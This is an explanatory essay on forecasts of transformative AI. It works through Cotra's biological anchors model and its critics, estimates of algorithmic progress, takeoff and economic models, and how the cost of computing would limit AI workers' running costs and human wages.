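Cotra put the price of computing in 2020 at one dollar per 10^17 FLOP. If that price halved twice by 2025, a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, and the largest training run, at $1 billion, could use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If better algorithms also halved the training requirement every 2.5 years, the medium-horizon estimate would fall from 3 × 10^34 to 7.5 × 10^33 FLOP by 2025. The largest run would still be too small by a factor of about 19 million, or 24 doublings.

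After 2025, spending adds half a doubling a year, and chips and algorithms add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, closing the gap takes almost 19 years. Spending would reach its ceiling of around $400 billion shortly before then, which delays the date slightly, to about 2044.

Cotra did this for her whole range of requirements to get a probability for each year. The probability for 2040, say, is the share of the range that a developer could afford by then. Epoch AI gives her results as about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, later than in the example partly because she limited how much algorithms could improve and allowed for requirements that nobody could ever meet.

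Her probabilities for 2036 varied widely with her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists them as 2 percent in the conservative case, 18 percent in the main case and 45 percent in the aggressive case.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. A rough test using the worked example suggests that the forecast depends heavily on improvements in chips, but no more than on improvements in algorithms. Chips provide 0.4 of the 1.3 doublings a year, a little under a third. If they stopped improving in 2025 and everything else went as Cotra expected, the date would move from 2044 to the early 2060s. The delay would be the same if algorithms stopped improving instead, because they have the same weight in the example.

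### How the assumptions turned out

Cotra's forecast of training compute has held up well so far. Her example gave 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, and the largest published estimate for any training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Some of this accuracy was luck, because Cotra later concluded that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. With that corrected, the $1 billion in her example would have bought about eight times as much computing as Grok 4 used.

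Other forecasters did much worse on spending. The median participant in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, replacing Cotra's assumptions about chips, spending and algorithms with the tournament's moves her median from about 2050 to about 2090. But a commenter on that post argued that the amount of computation needed for training matters far more, and that a distribution he found reasonable for that amount would give a median of around 2030 with her other inputs unchanged.

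Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports John Crox's comparison of her model's inputs with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox found 10.7-fold growth. Physical compute contributed a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3, compared with the factor of about 1.3 that Cotra had expected from algorithms. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

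In the worked example, raising algorithmic progress to threefold a year from 2020 onward, with all else equal, moves the date from 2044 to 2032. An error of that size in one growth rate shifts the forecast by more than a decade because it compounds every year. A tenfold error in the amount of computing power required would shift the 2044 date by only two or three years.

In 2022 Cotra shortened her forecast, giving a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036, with a median of about 2040. Her main reason was that she had come to think a much narrower system would be enough. She expected that AI able to automate most of AI research would soon produce systems that could do other kinds of work. Such AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and that need had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. Early in 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated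 AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

### Does the brain limit an unknown algorithm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected forecasts based on comparisons with the brain in a 2021 essay. He argued that the brain's use of a resource is a poor guide to how much a machine would need if it worked differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. FLOP seem more relevant than watts, but in his view the comparison has the same flaw unless one knows the machine's algorithm.

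He also expected researchers to find new methods before developers could afford the enormous training runs in Cotra's model. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane. Twenty years later people could, but it would be odd to describe that change as a steady gain in efficiency. If AI develops in the same way, a forecast that extends existing methods to 2050 will probably give too late a date.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the estimates are useful for setting bounds. Training one giant network is a brute-force approach, so if it would work by some date, a cleverer method could only bring that date forward. Cotra thought there was a 90 percent chance that training with 2020 algorithms would need no more computing than evolution used. AlphaStar had learned to play a complex game with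 less computing than all the animals in her calculation perform in one second, which suggests that training can be far more efficient than natural selection.

This reply answers only part of Yudkowsky's objection. Cotra published a median as well as an upper bound, and an upper bound can't support a median. If the computing power required could turn out to be much lower than any of her estimates, her probabilities for early years are too low. The upper bound also depends on having enough suitable training data and tasks, which computing power does not provide.

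The model's intermediate predictions are also hard to test. By Cotra's estimate, the networks of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. It is hard to tell whether GPT-3 fit this estimate, because it could write an essay but could not navigate a field as those animals can.

Events since then have partly supported both sides. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that there has been no revolution in methods, and that AI has improved fairly smoothly with effective compute, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right about the direction of her error. The retrospective also finds that keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network with horizons of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower estimates cancel out, so dropping the estimates based on evolution and the genome would not have helped much.

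The same essay confuses two quantities when it claims that the short-horizon estimate has been ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's *H* is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. Much of the training of language models is next-word prediction, where *H* is about a second, so their ability to do hour-long tasks may even be evidence that short horizons in training are enough.

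### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra based her assumption about how fast algorithms improve mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computing, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't work directly on a task that no system performs yet, as they can on a simple benchmark. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later found that the computing needed for image classification halved every nine months.

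*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing a language model needs to reach a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of about 3 a year. The 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

More recent estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI put progress at about 6 times a year, but considered anything from 1 to 50 times possible. The same month, MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

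| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 times | 26 |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 times | 13 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, text | 3 times | 6 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 times | 4 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 2.5 |

At 49 percent a year, chips take 17 years to improve a thousandfold. By all but the two lowest estimates in the table, algorithms therefore improve at least twice as fast as chips.

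The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model that is only slightly better at predicting text may be much better at answering questions, especially if its developer has trained it to follow instructions. Studies that use test questions therefore count improvements in data and later training that studies of text prediction mostly miss. Measured progress can also vary by a factor of ten between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

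Matching an existing ability is also easier than developing it first, because a follower knows that the ability is possible and can often train on the leader's output. MIRI's figure is therefore a poor guide to when the first drop-in worker will arrive. It is more useful for estimating how soon other companies could produce a similar one, which would affect the price of such workers.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) identifies a more basic problem with all these growth rates. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models to measure how much computing power each had saved. Together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they estimated from published results, added less than another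 factor of ten, so all the innovations they examined accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

Much of the missing gain depended on scale. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. Including gains of this kind, they could account for a nearly 7,000-fold improvement at the largest scale. They estimated that progress had been far slower for small models, at most about 1.5 times a year.

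Forecasters usually multiply growth in computing by growth in algorithmic efficiency, as if each would continue without the other. If part of the efficiency gain appears only when developers train larger models, then slower growth in computing also slows the gain from algorithms, and some of the progress that forecasters now attribute to software is partly due to better chips. MIRI's high figure for catching up seems to conflict with slow progress in small models, but both can be true if small models improve mainly through better data, including data that larger models produce.

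### How far current training runs are from the estimates

Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison must account for newer models' better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, 2025 algorithms were 243 times as efficient as those of 2020. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was then equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, or 12 times the lifetime estimate. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed, which counts against this estimate, as Cotra expected.

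The table shows when the largest training run would reach each of the other medians, starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025. In the first case, training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. In the second, developers stop increasing the money and time they put into each run, so training compute grows only as fast as chips improve. In the last, algorithms stop improving as well.

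| Estimate | Increase needed | Compute and algorithms continue | Chips and algorithms only | Chips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 80 times | 2027 | 2028 | 2036 |
| Genome | 25,000 times | 2029 | 2032 | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 250,000 times | 2030 | 2033 | 2056 |
| Long horizon | 800 million times | 2033 | 2039 | 2077 |
| Evolution | 800 billion times | 2035 | 2043 | 2094 |

Conventional chips cannot meet most of the dates in the last column. If hardware became free and energy efficiency reached the central estimate of its physical limit, a fixed budget would buy about 2,300 times as much computing as it does with an H100. That is enough only for the short-horizon estimate, so on Cotra's figures, better chips are sufficient on their own only if a network can learn the work from brief pieces of experience.

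The later dates in the first column are doubtful for a different reason, the cost of training. If spending kept growing at its current pace, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million in 2025 to over $200 billion by 2030.

The starting point is also uncertain. If algorithms had improved sixfold a year since 2020, Grok 4 would already have been within a factor of three of the short-horizon estimate. Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest model, but the leading companies don't disclose the training compute of their closed models, and there appear to be no published estimates for those released in 2026.

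### When AI speeds up its own development

Cotra's model assumes that chips and algorithms improve at a fixed rate until a transformative model exists. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in a 2023 model, whose lessons he later discussed in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. In his model, AI can do more tasks as effective compute grows, and each newly automated task can help with further research.

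Davidson measured progress from AI that can readily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that full automation would require about 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of the time, and that automating a fifth would require 10,000 times less. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, crossing this gap takes almost four years. At the 3.6-fold rate Cotra expected, it takes more than seven.

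AI could speed up progress by automating research. Suppose a project needs many kinds of task in fixed proportions, and AI does some of them at negligible cost. Once AI does a fifth of the work, the same staff can complete 1.25 times as many projects, because each one takes them only four fifths as much work. They can complete twice as many when AI does half the work and ten times as many when it does 90 percent, so the effect is small at first and grows rapidly near the end. Davidson also expected investors to spend more as AI became more useful. His median for the whole transition was about three years, and these two effects brought his median date for full automation forward from 2053 to 2043.

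The size of the gap is very uncertain because nobody knows how much more computing power a system would need to do all of the tasks than to do a fifth of them. Part of the gap could also be a lack of something other than computing power, such as records of how people do unusual or confidential work.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a median estimate that AI doubles the speed of coding, but the sources it cites disagree widely. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The geometric mean of the answers in an internal Anthropic survey was 4 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for all labour in AI research.

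Even a large speed-up in coding may speed up AI research much less, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Writing code in half the time doesn't let them test twice as many ideas on the same number of chips. The feedback in Davidson's model therefore depends partly on the supply of chips, at least until AI becomes good at choosing which experiments are worth running.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027

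In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that drop-in remote workers could plausibly arrive by about 2027. His method was simpler than Cotra's. He counted the orders of magnitude by which effective compute had grown from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), then estimated how much further it would grow in the following four years.

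He attributed about half an order of magnitude of growth a year to more computing and about the same to better algorithms. For the four years to the end of 2027, he expected two to three orders of magnitude from computing and one to three from algorithms. His best guess was about five in total, roughly as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", or making better use of abilities that a model already has, for example by letting it reason at length before it answers or letting it operate a computer.

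His forecast for computing is roughly on track. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By that estimate, Grok 4 used about 25 times as much, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude in a little over two years, or 0.6 a year. Better chips account for only about a quarter of recent growth in training compute, so this part of his forecast is mostly a forecast of spending.

His figure for algorithms matches the threefold annual gain for text prediction and is below most of the newer estimates. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of that gain comes from greater scale, so the two parts of his sum are not independent.

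Unhobbling has gone at least as well as he expected. Since 2024, developers have greatly improved models by letting them do more computing before they answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast significant further gains from fairly simple improvements to scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. Its author had previously thought AI would improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to improve considerably faster.

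Aschenbrenner's conclusion is less secure than these inputs. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright secondary-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size would produce something like a professional. But school years do not measure how much of a job a system can do. A model may pass professional exams and still be unable to keep track of a project for three months, which many employers would expect of a new employee.

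Current forecasts for a single occupation are somewhat later than 2027. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts an "automated coder" as having arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Most other office jobs are likely to take longer to automate, because much of a programmer's work can be checked automatically and there is a huge amount of code to train AI on.

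### If computing grows more slowly

Forecasts based on recent trends are most vulnerable to a slowdown in the growth of computing power, because much of that growth comes from spending. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. It estimates that if time horizons doubled every 170 days, models would take about four years to reach an 80 percent success rate on month-long tasks. It adds that growth in computing power would probably start to slow towards the end of that period.

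*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing would delay growth in AI time horizons, the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing because researchers need computing for experiments. Time horizons and computing both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the paper's assumption, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing grows half as fast, time horizons take twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's projections of its future computing, the paper estimates that models would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the 2019 to 2025 trend in time horizons continued.

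If budgets stopped growing and only chips kept improving, computing power would grow about a quarter as fast, measured in orders of magnitude. By the same rule, time horizons would then double about every 690 days instead of every 170, and month-long tasks would be 16 years away instead of four.

This calculation is pessimistic because Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that AI speeds up algorithmic research without more computing power. Their evidence that time horizons depend on computing power in this way is also limited, since both rose steadily over the same six years, as did many other things. A slowdown in the growth of computing power would be a much better test. If time horizons kept doubling at the old rate during the slowdown, algorithms would have to be improving largely without more chips.

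## Models of what an AI worker would cost to run

Once a developer has trained a model that can do a job, employers deciding whether to use it will compare the cost of running it with a person's wage. Forecasters' estimates of that cost depend largely on the value they assume for *F*, the computing speed one AI worker needs.

### A forecast of 0.4 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4 percent chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. They identified ten steps required for this, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities.

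| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
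| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give their lowest probability to the step on running costs. They centred their estimate of *F* on 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s because they think neurons do far more computing than most estimates assume. At that requirement, the hardware of 2023 was about five orders of magnitude too expensive, and they expected it to improve by at most two orders of magnitude in 15 years. This was a fair guess about chips. Epoch AI's recent figure for price-performance growth, 49 percent a year, would give 2.6 orders of magnitude in 15 years. Growth of 24 percent a year, the low end of the range since Nvidia's V100, would give 1.4.

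On these figures, hardware would still miss the target by a factor of about a thousand, so AI could reach $25 an hour only if the work needs much less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. A rough calculation based on their uncertainty about *F* gives a probability close to their 16 percent. In the earlier example, with chips at $2 an hour and 30 percent utilisation, $25 pays for an hour of work at 3.75 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A hundredfold improvement in hardware would raise that to 3.75 × 10^17. Suppose the possible values of *F* follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred between 10^20 and 10^21, with 80 percent of it within four orders of magnitude of the centre, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated. The chance that *F* is below 3.75 × 10^17 is then 17 percent.

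Moving the centre of the curve to 10^15, Carlsmith's central figure, raises the probability to about 80 percent, with the chips, prices and width of the curve unchanged.

The next table uses the same example to show how long chips alone would take to bring the cost down to $25.

| *F*, FLOP/s | Cost per hour now | Years to reach $25 at 49% a year | Years to reach $25 at 24% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
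| 10^15 | $6.70 | Already below | Already below |
| 10^16 | $67 | 2 to 3 | 5 |
| 10^17 | $670 | 8 | 15 |
| 10^18 | $6,700 | 14 | 26 |
| 10^19 | $67,000 | 20 | 37 |
| 10^20 | $670,000 | 26 | 47 |
| 10^21 | $6.7 million | 31 | 58 |

If an AI worker needs 10^20 FLOP/s, running it costs about 27,000 times too much. Even the 26 years in the table is optimistic, because conventional chips would probably reach their energy limit before improving that much. If it needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware is already affordable and only the software is missing.

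The assumed computing requirement therefore determines the result of the cost step, but not the whole forecast. If running costs were certain to fall below $25, the overall probability would rise from 0.4 percent to only 2.5 percent. A low requirement would also make the chip production step easier, since each worker would need fewer chips. Treating both hardware steps as certain gives 5.4 percent, and also leaving out robots, which office work doesn't need, gives 9 percent. The probability remains that low because of the two software steps and the five possible derailments.

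Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 46 percent chance that chip and power production would grow enough, because AI workers can be cheap without being plentiful. If an AI worker costs $25 an hour and a tenth of that pays for electricity, as with an H100, the worker draws 25 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A hundred million such workers would draw 2.5 terawatts, roughly 70 percent of the electricity the world now generates. With *F* at 10^15, an H100-based worker draws only about 2.3 kilowatts before cooling, so this step also depends heavily on *F*.

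### The dispute over multiplying the steps

Critics disputed the method as well as the inputs. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one commenter objected that forecasters can multiply probabilities only if the events are independent. Low running costs and a huge expansion of chip production are likely to occur together, so the chance of both should be higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

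If two events each have a 40 percent chance and always occur together, the chance of both is 40 percent, but multiplying the two figures gives 16 percent. Multiplying the probability of one event by the probability of the other given that the first has happened, which here is 100 percent, avoids this error. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had done this. They agreed that the steps are strongly correlated, and said that their forecast for chip production would have been far below 46 percent if they had not assumed success on the earlier steps.

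That answers the mathematical objection but leaves a practical one, which forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many steps tend to set the later probabilities too low, because it is hard to imagine a world where all the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 46 percent estimate for chip production assumes that AI already has the right algorithms, learns faster than people, costs less than $25 an hour and can control cheap robots. Investors in that world would have a very strong incentive to build chip factories and power stations. Whether 46 percent is too low depends mainly on how many years would be left to build them before 2043.

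Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged the risk of this fallacy and challenged readers to try their own numbers. They argued that a result above 10 percent requires probabilities that feel unreasonably high. With ten steps, the geometric mean would have to be about 79 percent, compared with 58 percent in their forecast. A mean of 79 percent doesn't seem unreasonable if each step makes the next one easier, which makes their challenge less persuasive.

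Another critic questioned the derailment steps, which together imply a 62 percent chance that something derails progress even if the five technical steps succeed. If the technical steps succeed only shortly before 2043, as a forecast this pessimistic implies, little time remains for a war or a depression to interfere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they meant disruptions on the way to AGI, such as a war that delays chip production. But then the technical probabilities have to assume no such disruptions. Otherwise the forecast counts them twice, as it would if the 46 percent for chips already allowed for a war over Taiwan.

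A chain of necessary steps also leaves out alternative routes. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* argued that if physical work is especially hard to automate, AI will probably automate research first, which will then help to automate physical work. The same commenter thought Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave too little weight to parallel learning, in which an AI system learns from many streams of experience at once. Developers already train most models this way, so a model can learn from more experience in a month than a person gets in a lifetime.

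These objections give good reason to think 0.4 percent is too low, but they don't establish the right figure. Anyone who accepts that an AI worker needs 10^20 FLOP/s should still expect running costs to be far above human wages in 2043, however the other steps turn out.

### When computing both automates tasks and runs workers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat the price of AI labour as a threshold that AI either meets or does not. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), an economic model that users can run with their own assumptions, automation happens gradually. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment in AI instead of taking it as given.

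In *GATE*, more training compute lets AI take over more kinds of tasks, and the compute used to run AI determines how many "digital workers" are available for those tasks.

Training models and running AI workers compete for the same chips. A company with a million H100s at 30 percent utilisation could use them all for a year to perform about 10^28 FLOP of training, or to run 300,000 workers that need 10^15 FLOP/s each. Splitting the chips equally would give it about 5 × 10^27 FLOP of training and 150,000 workers. The right split depends on whether more workers of the present kind are worth more than the ability to automate further tasks.

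*GATE* connects this choice to the rest of the economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms, which increases effective compute. This automates more tasks and raises output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment. The model slows this cycle by making rapid expansion expensive and letting users cap hardware efficiency. It also makes people and AI depend on each other, so if a few tasks still need people, they hold back total output even when AI does the rest very cheaply.

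In *GATE*, the size of the training run that would automate everything is an assumption that users choose, so the model can't provide evidence that any particular amount of computing would be enough. It draws on work by Moravec and Cotra for the idea that more computing leads to greater ability. Epoch AI lists several important omissions, including the availability and quality of training data. *GATE* also uses a single number for algorithmic progress, although some innovations help large models much more than small ones, and it does not distinguish office work from physical work.

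*GATE*'s investment figures also call for caution. The model replaces competing companies with an imaginary planner who chooses how much to invest to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. In the basic version, this planner knows exactly how much computing each further step of automation will take. Real investors don't, and may invest far less as a result. They also can't capture all the benefits of their research, because competitors copy it. Epoch AI offers optional versions of the model that address both problems.

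### Why one job can need very different amounts of computing

Even tasks within a single job can differ enormously in how much computing they take. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, economists Korinek and Suh (2024) note that a calculation that takes a computer one FLOP probably takes a person the equivalent of billions of FLOPs.

Differences of this size affect what employers would automate. In a hypothetical job, 90 percent of the hours go to tasks that need 10^12 FLOP/s and 10 percent to tasks that need 10^17. At $2 per chip-hour and 30 percent utilisation, the easy tasks would cost less than a cent an hour and the hard ones $670. An AI system doing the whole job would cost about $67 an hour on average, nearly all of it for the hard tasks.

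If a person earns $30 an hour, the employer would do better to automate the easy tasks and pay someone for the rest. An hour's worth of the job would then cost just over $3. Most of the work would be automated even though a drop-in AI worker would cost more than twice the wage. This assumes the employer can separate the tasks without losing much time to handovers, which is harder when difficult decisions are scattered through the day.

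If chips halved in price every two years, the full drop-in worker would cost less than $30 an hour in a little over two years. It would take about nine years to become cheaper than the mixed arrangement, because the AI's cost on the hard tasks would have to fall 22-fold, from $670 an hour to below $30.

### Running a model for longer instead of training a better one

Developers can also raise a model's performance by letting it do more computing each time it runs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between computing during training and computing during use, with programs that play the board game Hex. The programs searched through possible moves before choosing one, and a weakly trained program could match a better one by searching more. Training with ten times as much computing reduced the computing needed during play by a factor of about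 15 for the same performance.

Language models allow a similar exchange. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) cites OpenAI's finding that its models give predictably better answers when they deliberate for longer. A model can work through a problem in many steps, or try several solutions and keep the best. The benefit depends on whether it can identify a good solution. A model that writes code can run tests on it, but a model that drafts a business strategy may have no quick way to identify the best of ten drafts.

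Whether it is worth spending less on training in return for higher running costs depends on how much work the model will do. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on training and get a worker that costs $10 an hour to run. If the exchange rate in Hex applied, it could instead spend $100 million and get an equally good worker for $150 an hour. The cheaper training saves $900 million, but every hour of work costs $140 more. The extra running costs cancel out the saving after 6.4 million hours, about what 3,200 full-time employees work in a year.

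A lightly trained model is the better choice for a few difficult problems, but the developer should pay for more training if millions of copies will do office work. Developers may therefore get the first system able to do a job by letting the largest model they can afford to train think for a very long time. That system could cost far more than a person, and years might pass before AI could do the job at a competitive cost. Evidence that AI can do some work at great expense is still useful to forecasters, because it suggests that a larger training run could later make that work cheaper.

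### Wages when computing decides which tasks machines can do

Korinek and Suh ask what happens to wages as computing makes more work automatable. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computing a machine needs to do each task. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, and people have to do the rest. The threshold rises exponentially, in line with trends such as Moore's law.

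If human work has a maximum complexity, the threshold eventually passes it and machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh support this case by pointing out that the brain's computing power is finite, citing Carlsmith. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people.

The tasks in their model are complements, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. In an automated task, one unit of machinery does the same work as one unit of labour. A small example shows how this affects wages. Let *K* be the amount of machinery, *a* the automated share of tasks, and the amount of labour 1. With fairly strong complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and as long as people do only the tasks that machines can't, output is:

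**Output = 1 / (*a*² / *K* + (1 − *a*)²)**

The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. With three units of machinery, it changes as follows.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 75% or more | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and their work is valuable because it is scarce. Once machines do more than 50 percent of tasks, too many people compete for the rest and the wage falls. At 75 percent, a quarter of tasks still require a person, but some people have to go back to tasks that machines also do, so a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of machinery.

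More machinery delays the fall in wages. If *K* rises from three units to nine while 75 percent of tasks are automated, the wage rises from 1 to 4, because the extra machines do more of the automated work and make human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one of their simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover once investment catches up. If machines can do every task, however, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

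Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 5 years and within 20 years. These dates reflect AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, not data on chips. They also assume that a task can be automated as soon as enough computing power exists, which critics of hardware forecasts dispute.

The model also hides the cost of running AI. In the model, a task's complexity determines whether a machine can do it, but once it can, the same unit of machinery does simple and complex tasks equally well. With real chips, a task that needs a thousand times as much computing costs about a thousand times as much to run. People would therefore keep doing some tasks for years after machines became able to do them, because people would be cheaper.

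### The cost of computing as a limit on wages

Once AI can do the same work as a person, the price of computing limits what an employer will pay the person. Korinek expresses this in a simple model in which machines are added directly to labour, so that an hour from either contributes the same to output. He takes AGI as given and also assumes that robots able to do any physical work will soon follow. Under those assumptions the limit on the wage is:

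**Highest wage = (person's output / AI worker's output) × F × r / (u × p)**

An AI worker's hourly cost depends on how much computation it needs and what that computation costs to rent. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and an AI worker that needs 10^15 FLOP/s does equally good work. The AI costs $6.70 an hour in the usual example, and no employer who could use it would pay the bookkeeper more than that. If the bookkeeper gets 50 percent more done than the AI, the limit is $10. If chips improved by 49 percent a year and rental prices fell in step, the $6.70 limit would fall to 91 cents after five years. If the AI needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the limit is $6,700 an hour, so AI would not yet undercut the bookkeeper's wage.

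In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computing keeps growing and can do all economically valuable work. He separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for continued growth, from "accessory" work, which is not. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the accessory work. Wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace the worker.

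That value is an opportunity cost, meaning what the same computing could earn in its best other use, and it may be much higher than today's rent. Suppose AI research is so profitable that drug companies would pay $20 an hour for each chip. The 3.3 chips needed to replace the bookkeeper would then cost $67 an hour, so an employer would hire a person for $30 an hour instead. AI could do the bookkeeping, and would be cheaper than a person at a $2 rent, but there would be too few chips to make it worthwhile.

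If chips became abundant, what they could earn in other uses would eventually fall, and so would the limit on wages. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns during a shortage and no more than other capital afterwards. The shortage might last a long time.

Labour's share of income would shrink even if wages did not. If every worker is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers are equivalent to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s of useful computing. If AI provided 99 times as much and earned the same return on each operation, people would receive 1 percent of the combined income from labour and computing. If each worker were instead equivalent to 10^18 FLOP/s, AI would need a thousand times as many chips to reduce people's share to 1 percent.

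Some people would keep their jobs even at wages above the limit, because customers want a human. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything.

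## Tests of current systems on paid work, and what they cost

Forecasters have to guess how much computing a future AI worker will need, but researchers can measure how often current systems succeed at the work they already attempt and how much they cost to run. On well-defined programming tasks, AI can now cost far less than an engineer. It is much less reliable on the work people do in their jobs, and cheaper chips solve only part of that problem.

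### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced time horizons, the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete.

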